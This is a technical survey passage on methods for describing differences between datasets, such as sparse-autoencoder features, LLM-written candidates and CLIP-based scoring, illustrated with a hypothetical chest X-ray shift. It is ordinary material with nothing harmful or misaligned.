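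The clearest evidence on repeatability comes from a different task, finding properties that tend to occur together in texts. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations. The researchers also gave the texts directly to a language model, reshuffling them ten times. Even with its randomness setting at zero, the model found the combinations in some orders and missed them in others. The researchers didn't run this test for differences between datasets, but the SAE method's advantage should partly carry over, because the counts of active features don't depend on the order of the texts. The relabelling and merging steps use a language model, so the final wording could still vary from run to run.

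In large evaluations, simple classifiers and plain prompting detected a named concept better than sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are still useful for finding concepts nobody had specified. This suggests using SAE features to propose descriptions of a shift and another method to score them.

### Sparse autoencoders for images

LatentDiff, the system of Flora and colleagues, applies the approach to CLIP's image embeddings. It labels each feature by comparing the feature's direction in CLIP's space with the 20,000 common words and keeping the five closest, so no language model has to read anything. To measure change, it compares how a feature's activations are distributed in each set, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

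$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P\,\Vert\,\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q\,\Vert\,\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\big).$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions of one feature's activations, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The choice of measure affects which changes rank first. If a feature is simply on or off, going from 0% to 1% of images gives a divergence about 70 times as large as going from 50% to 51%. Subtracting frequencies, as Jiang and colleagues do, would give one percentage point in both cases. For a fault like the hospital's white line, the divergence is the better choice if the SAE has a feature for the line.

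In the photograph test described above, LatentDiff's features had an average similarity of 0.55 to the true label, where 1 means identical text. GSCLIP with the long list reached 0.47, and VisDiff, which writes its candidates freely from random samples, reached 0.30. VisDiff did worse when the differing object was rare, while rarity had no clear effect on LatentDiff. LatentDiff took just under an hour and VisDiff took 5.4 hours. When an exact word match was required, LatentDiff's first answer was right in 7.8% of cases (about 14 out of 180), far less often than a similarity of 0.55 might suggest. With MetaShift's 66 candidates, it was right in 46% of cases, compared with 30% for GSCLIP. The GSCLIP figures for MetaShift match the ones from 2022, so the two systems may not have been tested on the same dataset pairs.

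Embedding more than a million ImageNet photographs took about ten hours on one processor, and each later comparison took minutes. The average similarity was 0.41. When the missing category was "protective cover", the best feature was labeled "armor", and for "establishment" it was labeled "apartment". Such labels are related to the missing categories, but an operator could easily misread them.

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2025) compared four large image collections, with over 30 million images in total. They grouped SAE features into 100 topics and measured how often each topic was active. ImageNet had more animals and plants and fewer people than the three collections from the web, one of which had especially many images containing text. These differences fit what is known about how the collections were built. Girrbach and Akata present the method as a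 way to avoid expensive labelling by multimodal models. However, they named the features from captions that a vision-language model had written for every image, so at least the first run did not avoid that expense.

### What a list cannot name

The most obvious weakness of a fixed list is that it may lack the concept needed. Flora and colleagues found photographs for which no SAE feature matched the missing object. To describe these, they ranked images with a classifier, captioned the top ten from each set and asked a language model for the difference. Three SAE features plus two of these descriptions raised the average similarity from 0.55 to 0.68, which is fairly direct evidence that free-form descriptions cover things the list lacks. They also suggest training SAEs on medical images for medical uses. This would probably be necessary, since common English words and web photographs are a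 poor basis for naming a lateral view or a detector fault.

About 4,000 features of the SAE that Jiang and colleagues used had no label, possibly because Goodfire, the company that trained it, had removed many harmful features. A team monitoring a chatbot for abuse would then lack the features it needs. Girrbach and Akata found that some image features are hard to describe in words and end up labelled with common, uninformative ones. A list of features also can't recover what the underlying embedding leaves out. For Japanese woodblock prints, Girrbach and Akata switched from image embeddings to captions because the embeddings represented complex artistic themes poorly.

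Filters can also remove the concept that changed. LatentDiff discards the 10% of features that are most active across both sets, and Girrbach and Akata drop topics active in more than 30% of images on average. Both rules remove "chest X-ray", as intended. But if the share of portable films rose from 35% to 60%, the average would be 47.5%, and the second rule would drop that topic too.

Changes in how concepts combine are even harder to detect. Suppose the reference and deployment sets each contain 1,000 films, of which 200 are portable and 500 show women. In the reference set, 100 of the portable films show women, and in the deployment set all 200 do. The totals for "portable" and "woman" are the same in both sets, so a method that compares one concept at a time finds no difference. Comparing pairs of features would detect the change, but 65,536 features form about 2.1 billion pairs. A language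 model that writes its own candidates can propose "portable films of women" as a single candidate, if the examples it receives show the pattern.

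## Candidates written by a language model

D3, D5 and VisDiff give a language model (GPT-3 or GPT-4) examples from both sets and have it write the candidates, instead of using a fixed list.

### How D3 prompts GPT-3

D3's prompt consists of five texts from each set and an unfinished sentence for GPT-3 to complete, "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". The prompt contains so few texts because it could hold only 2,048 tokens.

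To choose these texts, Zhong and colleagues ranked the texts in each set with a classifier, the smaller language model RoBERTa-Large. They built ten prompts from the top 5% of texts, ten from the top 20% and ten from all texts. They took two completions of each prompt, for 60 candidates in total. Using three levels is sensible because the top 5% shows the clearest difference but may contain only one narrow kind of text.

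Without restrictions, GPT-3 typically wrote completions like "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This example makes two claims, and the second is about a whole group. D3's scorer compares one text from each set at a time, so it can't use a claim about a group. D3 therefore blocks words such as "group" and ends each completion at the first comma or full stop.

The rule excludes descriptions of some real shifts, because those shifts are properties of a set and not of any single item in it. If a chatbot's users begin to ask about a wider range of topics, each question may look as ordinary as before. "Covers many topics" would be the right description, but no single question is an example of it.

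### Training the proposer on invented differences

GPT-3 hadn't been trained to describe differences, and no dataset existed for the purpose, so Zhong and colleagues built one, starting with the descriptions. They wrote ten by hand and used GPT-3 to extend the list to 302, ranging from "contains the word 'yay' at the end of the sentence" to "supports universal healthcare".

GPT-3 then wrote texts to fit each description. The researchers blocked certain words so that "I love school" could not serve as an example of "loves school". Texts written for other descriptions served as counterexamples. This doesn't work for a description like "uses past tense", because many unrelated texts satisfy it. For those descriptions, the researchers used texts written for an opposite, such as "uses future tense". Crowdworkers checked whether the texts fitted their descriptions. During fine-tuning, GPT-3 received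 five texts that fitted a description and five that did not, and learned to output the description.

The test used 54 real classification tasks, such as telling sports news from other news. Each task's two classes served as the two sets, and people had already written descriptions of the positive class. The researchers rated each system's top five descriptions against the human ones without knowing which system had produced them. The table counts tasks by the rating of the best of the five descriptions.

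| System | Same meaning | Close | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3, fine-tuned, with scorer | 31 | 10 | 76% |
| Smaller GPT-3, fine-tuned, with scorer | 22 | 11 | 61% |
| Smaller GPT-3, not fine-tuned, with scorer | 11 | 6 | 31% |
| Smaller GPT-3, not fine-tuned, no scorer | 4 | 0 | 7% |
| Training descriptions only, with scorer | 5 | 5 | 19% |

The last row is a control that could only repeat descriptions from the training list. Its low score shows that the fine-tuned models had learned more than how to repeat the list.

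The 76% is a lenient score because it counts near matches and takes the best of five answers. The best system's first answer had the same meaning as a human description in only 13 of the 54 tasks and was close in 19 more. The tasks were also easier than most shifts, since the property that defines a class should hold for nearly all of one set and little of the other. But in the hospital, "portable" is true of only a minority of the deployment films.

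In another way, the figure understates how well the system did. One dataset was supposed to separate subjective sentences from objective ones, but D3 described the two classes as film reviews and plot summaries. The raters marked both answers as unrelated to the human descriptions. Zhong and colleagues then reread the 2004 paper that introduced the dataset and found that its creators had taken the sentences from those two sources. Two of the best system's six complete failures were therefore more accurate than the reference answers.

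The researchers also tried D3 on differences between datasets built for the same task. SNLI and MNLI both contain sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from another, but SNLI's sentences come from image captions. For SNLI, D3 generated the description "describes a picture", which closely matches the cause of the shift.

For a collection of spam messages, D3 produced the description that the spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". The researchers then took a spam classifier trained on the collection and tested it on ten of their own work messages that contained links. It marked all ten as spam, but none after the researchers removed the links.

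### Adding the user's goal

D3's prompt does not include the reason for comparing the two sets. D5 adds a short text explaining where the data came from, how the two sets differ in origin, who is asking and what they want to understand. For example, a hospital comparing radiology reports could write that it maintains a pneumonia classifier and wants to know whether the way X-rays are taken has changed. D5 also uses a later version of GPT-3 with room for up to 25 texts from each set.

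Zhong and colleagues evaluated validity and relevance separately. To estimate validity, three crowdworkers read one text and one description at a time and rated whether the description fit the text, on a scale from "certainly no" (0) to "certainly yes" (1). Relevance was scored 0, 1 or 2, on the assumption that the description was true. If the goal is to understand the style of good essays, "write in first person" scores 2, "use the word 'I'" scores 1 and "argue for abortion" scores 0.

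To measure how including the goal in the prompt affects relevance, the researchers took 100 problems from OpenD5, their collection of 675 real comparisons in business, politics, health and other fields. Three of the researchers rated 400 candidates without knowing which prompts had included the goal. Including it raised the share of fully relevant candidates from 52% to 79% and reduced the share of irrelevant ones from 32% to 12%. Crowdworkers also preferred the candidates written with the goal, but by a much smaller margin, with average scores of 1.56 with the goal and 1.44 without it. Their scores barely correlated with the researchers' scores.

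A second benchmark, SynD5, has known answers. Each of its 300 problems contains two differences, an obvious one that the user didn't ask about and a less obvious one that the user did. One set might be in English and mostly about sports, the other in French and mostly about art, with a goal that asks about topics. "Is sports-related" is then correct and "is in English" is wrong. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the results were:

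| | With the goal | Without the goal |
|---|---|---|
| With the scorer | 27% | 15% |
| Without the scorer | 8% | 5% |

Some of the wrong answers were similar to the correct ones. Counting these as correct raises the figures in the top row to 53% and 43%. In a version built from New York Times articles, GPT-4 with the scorer reached 55% with the goal and 28% without it.

SynD5 is designed to favour systems that use a goal, and it gives no credit for simply reporting the most obvious difference. This suits a researcher with a specific question, but a team that has just received a shift alarm often doesn't have one. If a data pipeline fault had started delivering French texts, the team would need to know about the change of language, even though SynD5 would mark that answer wrong. It would be safer to generate candidates both with and without a goal and score them all together.

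On all of OpenD5, the system reported 3,296 differences. The researchers picked 21 for crowdworkers to check and kept the 13 that passed a significance test. The description "mentions lack of legroom" was true more often of reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary than of reviews of Air Canada, with a validity of 0.16. "Discusses coronavirus-related topics" was true more often of headlines from 2020 than of those from 2019, with a validity of 0.21. The system had estimated 0.38 and 0.27, and its estimates were higher than the crowdworkers' for all 13 differences. The researchers chose the 21 partly because they seemed likely to pass, so the result is weak evidence about the other 3,275.

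D5 also compared SNLI with MNLI, and one of its 13 confirmed differences was that SNLI "involves physical activity, such as walking, playing, climbing, or biking". This is true, and photographs often show people doing such things, but a reader would have to infer from this description that the sentences were captions. D3's "describes a picture" makes that clear.

### Three ways to give images to a proposer

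A language model can read texts directly, but images require an extra step, for which Dunlap and colleagues compared three methods. Each method produces ten candidates from twenty random images per set, then repeats this twice with new images, for up to thirty candidates in total.

- **Captions:** BLIP-2, a model that writes text about images, captions all forty images in response to the prompt "Describe this image in detail." GPT-4 then receives the captions, labelled Group A and Group B, and lists ten concepts more likely to be true of Group A.
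- **A grid of images:** The forty images become one large picture with four rows of ten, the top two rows from one set and the bottom two from the other. A VLM, either LLaVA-1.5 or GPT-4V, receives this picture and lists the differences.
- **Subtracted embeddings:** BLIP-2 converts each image to an embedding. The system averages the embeddings in each set and subtracts one average from the other. The part of BLIP-2 that normally writes a caption from one image's embedding then writes ten texts from this difference.

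VisDiff uses captions, which worked best on the hardest image pairs and cost less than GPT-4V. The grid's weakness is probably that shrinking the images loses detail. If a model accepts pictures 1,000 pixels wide and each row of the grid holds ten films, each film is only 100 pixels wide. A line two pixels wide on a film 2,000 pixels wide would shrink to a tenth of a pixel and disappear.

Subtraction did well when one set had a style that the other lacked, such as clipart compared with photographs, and badly when both sets had something of their own, such as cats compared with dogs. Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, for "clipart", "cat" and "dog". A clipart cat is (1, 1, 0) and a photograph of a cat is (0, 1, 0), so the difference is

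$$(1,1,0)-(0,1,0)=(1,0,0),$$

which means clipart and nothing else. The caption writer can put this into words because it resembles the embedding of a real image. For photographs of cats and dogs, the difference is

$$(0,1,0)-(0,0,1)=(0,1,-1).$$

Subtracting one image embedding from another gives the captioning model an input that matches no real image and is unlike anything in its training. Dunlap and colleagues believe an explanation of this kind, and it fits their results.

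The hospital's shift resembles the case of cats and dogs. Let $\mu_P$ be the average embedding of portable films and $\mu_S$ that of standing films. If each kind of film looks the same as before, subtracting the reference average from the deployment average gives

$$(0.35\mu_P+0.65\mu_S)-(0.10\mu_P+0.90\mu_S)=0.25(\mu_P-\mu_S).$$

The result contains a negative standing film, and it is only a quarter as long as the difference between the two kinds. Random variation between samples of twenty could easily hide it.

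Ranking a fixed list of phrases works better with such a vector. In the three-number example, the dot product of (0, 1, −1) is 1 with "cat", 0 with "clipart" and −1 with "dog", so "cat" ranks first. Domino can subtract embeddings and still find a suitable phrase because it only has to choose words, not write them.

### From captions to candidates

Suppose the hospital uses the caption method and asks the captioning model for the view, the patient's position and any visible devices. For a typical sample of twenty films from each set, an accurate model might produce these captions:

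| Caption | Deployment | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Frontal view, patient standing" | 7 | 10 |
| "Side view, patient standing" | 6 | 8 |
| "Frontal view, patient lying in bed" | 3 | 1 |
| "Frontal view, patient lying in bed, breathing tube" | 4 | 1 |

The language model receives the forty captions and might return this first draft:

1. "patient lying in bed"
2. "more breathing tubes than in Group B"
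3. "various medical devices (tubes, wires, drains)"
4. "captions that mention a bed"
5. "elderly patient"

The first candidate can be scored as written. The second is true, but it compares the number of breathing tubes in two groups, so it can't be checked on a single film. Rewritten as "breathing tube", it can be checked on each film, and it applies to four of the twenty deployment films and one of the twenty reference films.

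D5 does this rewriting automatically. Software looks for comparative words such as "more" or "longer", and if it finds one, GPT-3 rewrites the candidate. For example, "is more likely to include slang or colloquial terms" becomes "includes slang or colloquial terms". Some flawed candidates get through because they contain no comparative word. In a comparison of reviews of two airlines, the proposer wrote "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Taken literally, this can be true only of reviews of American Airlines, so it would count as a difference even if customers complained about both airlines' staff equally often.

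VisDiff tries to prevent bad candidates instead. Its prompt includes seven faulty candidates with corrections, such as "Insects (cockroach, dragonfly, grasshopper)" corrected to "insects". The same kind of correction would turn the hospital's third candidate into "medical devices", which is easier to score but less precise, since it also fits a standing patient with a pacemaker.

The fourth candidate describes the captions, not the films, and should be deleted or merged with the first. VisDiff prompts GPT-4 for properties of the images, but GPT-4 still proposed "repetition of 'bonsai' in the caption" for one pair of image sets. The fifth candidate is a guess, because no caption gives a patient's age, and only a check against the films would show whether it is right.

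The best candidate is "patient lying in bed", which fits seven deployment films and two reference films. The word "portable" isn't on the list, because the captions describe the patient, not the machine. A good language model might infer "portable", but if it didn't, the team would have to.

Small samples also produce differences that aren't real. Suppose a property is present in 30% of both sets. In samples of twenty films from each set, it will appear in at least four more deployment films than reference films about 11% of the time. If the captions mentioned thirty unrelated properties of this kind, about three would look like differences by chance.

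### What captions lose and prompts steer

The example worked because the captions included the patient's position. With the general prompt that VisDiff uses, BLIP-2's captions averaged 41 characters, about the length of "a black and white x-ray of a human chest". If all forty captions read like that, GPT-4 could not find the difference, however well it reasoned. VisDiff missed the difference between photographs of cupcakes topped with buttercream and cupcakes topped with fondant because the captions were too generic to include the topping.

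Longer captions don't necessarily make VisDiff more accurate. With LLaVA-1.5's captions, which averaged 391 characters, it did about as well overall as with shorter ones, and somewhat worse on the hardest pairs. Accuracy also fell when GPT-4 received more than twenty captions from each set. The captions need to include the detail that changed, and Dunlap and colleagues expect that caption prompts written for a particular field would help.

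But a specific prompt narrows what the captions cover. The hospital's question about view, position and devices would reveal the portable films, but the answers probably wouldn't mention a thin white line from a damaged detector. GPT-4 would then miss the line, because it receives only the text. A team could caption the same films twice, once with questions about the patient and once with questions about image quality.

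The proposer's prompt also influences the candidates. VisDiff's prompt includes sample answers such as "low quality", "cars from a side view" and "a joyful atmosphere", which indicate that quality, viewpoint and mood count as differences. D5's prompt can also include sample answers, and D5's developers checked that the differences they presented were not copies of these samples. They did not test how much the results depend on the prompt's wording, because of the cost.

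The choice of examples can also steer the proposer. With 25 texts on each side of the prompt, D5 lets any single word appear in at most about six more texts on one side than on the other. This is meant to avoid trivial candidates such as "uses the word 'hey'", which word counts would find anyway. But if the hospital applied D5 to its radiology reports, and the word "portable" appeared in most of the top-ranked deployment reports and almost none of the reference reports, the limit would exclude many of the reports that best show the change. A team that uses D5 should therefore also run a word count.

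### Describing each set separately

Riccio, Galati and colleagues (2025), in *ImageSet2Text*, replaced single captions with a summary of a whole set, built up by asking questions. The summary is a graph of short statements, each with a subject, a property and a value. It begins with the subject "image" and three open properties, which are content, background and style. Each round then has four steps:

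1. A language model writes a question about one open property, and a VLM answers it for ten random images.
2. The language model condenses the answers into a statement, such as "desert, colour, golden yellow", and suggests what to ask next.
3. WordNet, a database of word meanings, supplies more general versions, such as "desert, colour, warm colour".
4. A CLIP model checks the versions on the whole set, from general to specific, and the system keeps the most specific one that holds for at least 80% of the images.

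This continues until no open properties remain or five rounds in a row add nothing. The questions follow from earlier answers, so the system can find details that a general caption would omit.

The researchers built such graphs for both sets in each of VisDiff's test pairs and gave them to VisDiff's proposer in place of captions. Accuracy rose slightly, by about five percentage points on the hardest pairs. In a smaller test, the system was 90% accurate when it stored its findings in a graph and 77% accurate when it kept a running text, but with only 15 pairs this is a difference of two correct answers.

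The 80% rule makes the method a poor fit for most shifts. Portable films are a minority in both of the hospital's sets, so neither graph would include them. Both graphs would describe black-and-white chest X-rays, and the proposer would find no difference. The method did well in the test because every image in those sets was supposed to show the stated property. Lowering the threshold to 30% would add "portable" to the deployment graph, but it would also add many more statements that hold equally in both sets.

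### Comparing matched images

*Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) introduces CompCon, which removes shared content by comparing two image generators on the same prompts. For each prompt, a VLM receives a small grid with the first generator's images in the top row and the second's below, and lists what appears more in the top row. Because both rows illustrate the same prompt, their subject is mostly the same, and the remaining differences are in how each generator depicts it. CompCon collects the attributes from many prompts, ranks them with CLIP and uses a language model to remove duplicates such as "flames" and "fire".

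CompCon then looks for the kind of prompt that triggers each attribute. A language model compares prompts that produced the difference with prompts that did not, and proposes a description such as "strong emotions". The system writes new prompts to fit this description, generates the images and counts how often the attribute appears in one generator's images but not the other's. It repeats this with the new results and keeps the description that worked most often. For example, CompCon found that the generator PixArt adds flames to scenes of strong emotion and wet streets to scenes of loneliness.

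A result that gives both a difference and the inputs where it appears would be useful for monitoring too. "A white line, on films from the second detector" is much more helpful than "a white line". A hospital can't order new X-rays to test a guess, but it could search its stored films, much as CompCon can search a stored collection of prompts. Matching is harder, because the team would have to pair each deployment film with a similar reference film, for example one with the same view and a patient of similar age. Anything used for matching can't appear as a difference, so pairing portable films with portable films would hide any difference due to the new ward.

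### What changes when a model accepts many images

Many current models accept dozens of separate images in one request, so the images don't need to be combined into a grid and each film can keep much more of its detail. Captions also become optional, so the model can look for differences that captions would have left out. GPT-4V came close to the caption method even with the grid, which suggests that direct comparison would now do better, though a comparison from 2023 isn't enough to confirm this.

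Larger samples would help with rare changes. If 1% of films have a white line, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one, compared with 18% for a sample of 20. But the sample of 200 would contain only about two such films on average, and the model would have to detect a thin line on them, so selecting likely examples first, with a classifier or a witness function, would still be worthwhile.

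The proposer's prompt matters as much as before, since a model that receives the films directly can still overlook what it wasn't asked about. Cost also limits how much data the model can read. If each film took 1,000 tokens, reading the hospital's two sets of 1,000 films once would take two million tokens, so the proposer would probably still work from a sample.

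## Scoring each candidate on all the data

Checking the candidates on the full sets makes it much easier to reject those that arose by chance in a small sample. If a property is present in 30% of the films in each hospital's set, its share will typically differ by about 14 percentage points between samples of twenty films from each set, but by only about 2 points between samples of 1,000.

Scoring the candidates ranks them better than keeping the order in which the proposer lists them. Dunlap and colleagues ran VisDiff with and without its scorer on their 50 hardest image pairs. Scoring raised accuracy from 54% to 61% for the first answer, and from 68% to 80% for the best of the first five.

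Scoring also helps to reject differences that don't exist. Truetsch and colleagues tested a shortcut in which a VLM received 100 images from each set and both proposed and ranked the descriptions. They then shuffled the two sets completely, so that no difference remained. The VLM still named the original difference in 35% of cases, probably because it could see two kinds of image in the mixture. Averaging scores over each full set would show that each kind was equally common in the two sets.

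### The difference score and the AUROC

Let $v(x,y)$ measure how well candidate $y$ fits image $x$. With $n$ deployment images $x'_j$ and $m$ reference images $x_i$, the difference score is

$$s_y=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}v(x'_j,y)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}v(x_i,y).$$

If $v$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", this estimates D5's validity, using a model instead of the human raters.

The table shows ten invented films, with each film's cosine similarity to "portable chest X-ray" and, in brackets, whether it really is portable.

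| Set | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 0.31 (yes) | 0.29 (yes) | 0.24 (yes) | 0.22 (no) | 0.20 (no) |
| Reference | 0.27 (yes) | 0.23 (no) | 0.21 (no) | 0.19 (no) | 0.18 (no) |

With the yes/no answers, the difference score is 3/5 − 1/5 = 0.40. With the similarities, it is 0.252 − 0.216 = 0.036. The second score is hard to interpret because the typical value and spread of cosine similarities differ from phrase to phrase.

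For continuous scores, VisDiff therefore uses the AUROC, which is the share of deployment-reference pairs in which the deployment image has the higher score. Ties count half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_y=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\mathbf{1}[v(x'_j,y)>v(x_i,y)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[v(x'_j,y)=v(x_i,y)]\Big).$$

Pairing each of the five deployment films with each of the five reference films gives 25 pairs. The deployment films, from left to right, score higher than 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2 reference films, which is 19 pairs in total, so the AUROC is 19/25 = 0.76. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the first deployment film's similarity were 0.90 instead of 0.31, the AUROC would still be 0.76, but the difference in means would rise from 0.036 to 0.154. On Dunlap and colleagues' benchmark, ranking by AUROC made the first answer 1 to 6 percentage points more accurate than ranking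 by the difference in means.

For yes/no scores, the two measures contain the same information, since

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_y=\frac{1+s_y}{2}.$$

The hospital's "portable scan", with a validity of 0.25, would therefore have an AUROC of only 0.625 even if the scorer made no mistakes. Low values are normal for real shifts. When Truetsch and colleagues compared pedestrians in Singapore with pedestrians in Boston, descriptions such as "people wearing work vests" and "people wearing t-shirts" had AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.55. With a perfect yes/no scorer, that would mean a difference of 8 to 9 percentage points between the two cities. Real scorers make errors, so the true difference could well be larger. The researchers found support for all of the top eight descriptions, either in the dataset's annotations or in outside sources such as average temperatures.

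A high AUROC doesn't mean that a phrase is true of many images. In a comparison of flying birds with flying aeroplanes, "Images of seagulls in flight" scored higher than "birds in flight". The reason may be that almost any bird looks more like a seagull than an aeroplane does. This is more likely than the explanation Dunlap and colleagues give, outliers among the similarities, because a few outliers can't change an AUROC much. The AUROC involves no threshold above which a phrase counts as true, so a phrase could separate two sets perfectly and fit hardly any image in either.

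### Three scorers and their cost

VisDiff scores each candidate by the cosine similarity between the image and phrase embeddings. It computes these embeddings with a large CLIP model, while Truetsch and colleagues use SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same general type.

Another option is to ask a VLM about every image. Dunlap and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 each image with the question "Does this image contain {hypothesis}?", replacing {hypothesis} with the candidate. This wording suits objects, such as "breathing tube", better than properties, such as "blurred".

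A language model can also answer the question from a caption instead of the image. Dunlap and colleagues used captions from BLIP-2 and an open language model, Vicuna-1.5. One worked example in their prompt counts "a smartphone in the forest" as a match for "an ipod in the forest", which encourages lenient answers. Generic captions are a bigger problem. If no caption mentions the patient's position, the answer for "patient lying in bed" will be "no" for every film, and the candidate will score zero even if it is correct.

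The costs differ greatly. With $M$ candidates and $N$ images, embedding similarity needs about $M+N$ encodings, because each image and each phrase needs encoding only once. The question-based scorers need $M\times N$ queries. For 30 candidates and the hospital's 2,000 films:

| Scorer | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 2,030 encodings |
| Question about the image | 60,000 VLM queries |
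| Question about the caption | 2,000 captions and 60,000 text queries |

Each additional candidate takes one more encoding if scored by embedding similarity, or 2,000 more queries if scored by either kind of question. At 1,000 tokens per film, the 60,000 VLM queries would use 60 million tokens. Putting all 30 candidates into one query per film would cut the number of queries to 2,000, but the answers might then influence one another.

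Dunlap and colleagues found that embedding similarity was the most accurate of the three and needed the least computation. They think it was more accurate mainly because cosines are continuous, while they recorded the answers only as "yes" or "no". Truetsch and colleagues chose embedding similarity in 2026 because of this comparison. But the comparison dates from 2023 and would be worth repeating. VLMs have improved a lot since LLaVA-1.5, and the probability a VLM assigns to "yes" could serve as a continuous score.

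A team could also combine the two methods, ranking all 30 candidates by embedding similarity and then asking a VLM about the best five on 200 random films from each set. That takes only 2,000 queries. However, the embedding ranking may leave the right candidate out of the top five, which is quite likely for some kinds of phrase.

### What embedding similarity gets wrong

Negation is the clearest case. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP-type models on matching an image to one of four descriptions that differed in what they affirmed or denied. The best result was 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. On one collection of photographs, CLIP was right on 82% of the questions whose correct answer named something in the image, but on only 3% of those whose correct answer named something as absent. A score so far below chance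 suggests a systematic error. The models often chose a description that denied a visible object, apparently because the object's name matched the image and the "not" made little difference. Larger models did no better. On chest X-rays, the performance of two medical models fell by 15.8% and 33.2% when they had to choose between "shows Lung Opacity" and "does not show Lung Opacity" instead of between two findings.

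One cause is that few training captions contain a negation, at most 0.7% according to *Not Just What's There* (2026).

This matters for shifts in which something disappears. Suppose staff on the new ward often leave out the letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and the share of films with a marker falls from 95% to 60%. The correct description, "no side marker", has a validity of 0.35, and a perfect scorer would give it an AUROC of 0.675. If the encoder treats the phrase like "side marker", the AUROC becomes 0.325 and the correct description drops to the bottom of the ranking. The team can avoid this by also running the comparison in the other direction, where "side marker" correctly describes the reference set.

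Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, found that a simple classifier on an inner layer of CLIP's text encoder could distinguish negated captions from ordinary ones with at least 99% accuracy, so the information about negation isn't entirely missing. When they shifted the encoder's activations along the direction the classifier had learned, the share of image searches with a correct first result rose from 45% to 54%. That improvement is not enough to score negated candidates reliably. The result also suggests that different negations share a common direction, which is the suspected weakness in GSCLIP's use of negated sentences.

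Sammani and colleagues graded the search results by asking a VLM whether the unwanted object was in each image and counting "no" as correct. A shift scorer could handle "no side marker" the same way, by checking each film for a side marker and counting the films without one.

Embedding similarity is also poor at matching properties to the right objects. For a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, a scorer should rate "an orange square and a blue triangle" above "a blue square and an orange triangle". Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested CLIP on such choices with three sets of artificial scenes. It picked the right caption 56%, 51% and 50% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a chest X-ray, "dense left lung, clear right lung" would probably score about the same as the phrase with the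 sides swapped.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the problem lies in the geometry. They start from the requirement that an image of two objects should be close to the embeddings of both and far from those of everything else. The best position for it is then the sum of the two objects' embeddings, scaled to length 1. A property such as colour adds a further vector to its object. Leaving out the weights, an image of a red car and a black ball has the embedding

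$$(e_{\text{car}}+e_{\text{red}})+(e_{\text{ball}}+e_{\text{black}})=(e_{\text{car}}+e_{\text{black}})+(e_{\text{ball}}+e_{\text{red}}),$$

which is also the embedding of a black car and a red ball. Similar arguments cover spatial relations and negation. Kang and colleagues also tested existing models, including SigLIP, the predecessor of the scorer in the driving study. The last column gives their own alternative, which keeps the similarity of every word to every patch of the image and trains a small network on the resulting table.

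| Test (accuracy, %) | CLIP | SigLIP | Guessing | Word-patch table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of objects, artificial scenes | 22.2 | 13.3 | 25 | 39.9 |
| Properties of objects, photographs | 61.3 | 48.4 | 50 | 68.1 |
| Spatial relations, WhatsUp | 31.9 | 26.0 | 25 | 63.7 |
| Spatial relations, COCO photographs | 47.0 | 47.4 | 50 | 72.4 |
| Negation, COCO photographs | 39.2 | 26.3 | 25 | 48.6 |

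The two studies disagree on whether the embeddings can be repaired. Kang and colleagues argue that neither retraining nor re-projecting them can help, but their proof concerns an ideal space that meets every condition exactly, which real embeddings only roughly resemble. Koishigarina and colleagues recovered an object's colour from CLIP's image embeddings with 96% accuracy and improved the matching with a single linear transformation of the text embeddings. Real embeddings evidently retain more information than the idealised sum, although the ordinary cosine barely reflects it.

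The sum is still a useful model of how the scorer fails. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 films in each set are portable and 500 show women, but the number of portable films of women rises from 100 to 200. "Portable film of a woman" has a validity of 0.10 and should have an AUROC of 0.55. If the scorer adds one point for "portable" and one for "woman", the average is 0.7 in both sets, so the difference score is zero. The AUROC is 0.485, slightly below chance. A language model can propose this combination, but embedding similarity may then reject it.

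Dunlap and colleagues saw similar failures in VisDiff. Candidates such as "a plant to the left of the couch" often ranked too low, and small changes in wording could change the similarity a lot. Averaging the embeddings of several wordings would reduce this sensitivity with little extra computation. Koishigarina and colleagues also cite earlier work in which CLIP's text encoder handled numbers poorly, so a program that counts wires is better suited to checking "three or more wires".

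### High scores from correlated features

A false description can score as well as the true one. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) note in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* that an image embedding summarises the whole image and typically mixes several properties. A phrase's similarity to an image can therefore rise because of something the phrase doesn't mention.

Suppose half of the patients in each hospital set are elderly, on portable and standing films alike. The candidate "elderly patient" is then wrong, because it doesn't distinguish the two sets. But suppose the encoder learned from captions that often described elderly patients in bed, so the phrase's similarity to a film is 0.20, plus 0.02 if the patient is elderly and 0.03 if the film is portable. Every portable film then scores higher than every standing film, and the AUROC is 0.625, the same as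 a perfect scorer would give "portable scan".

If the team can identify the portable films, it can compare only those. "Elderly patient" then has an AUROC of 0.5, and the apparent difference disappears. Asking a VLM about each film might also rule out the candidate, unless the VLM also infers the patient's age from the bed.

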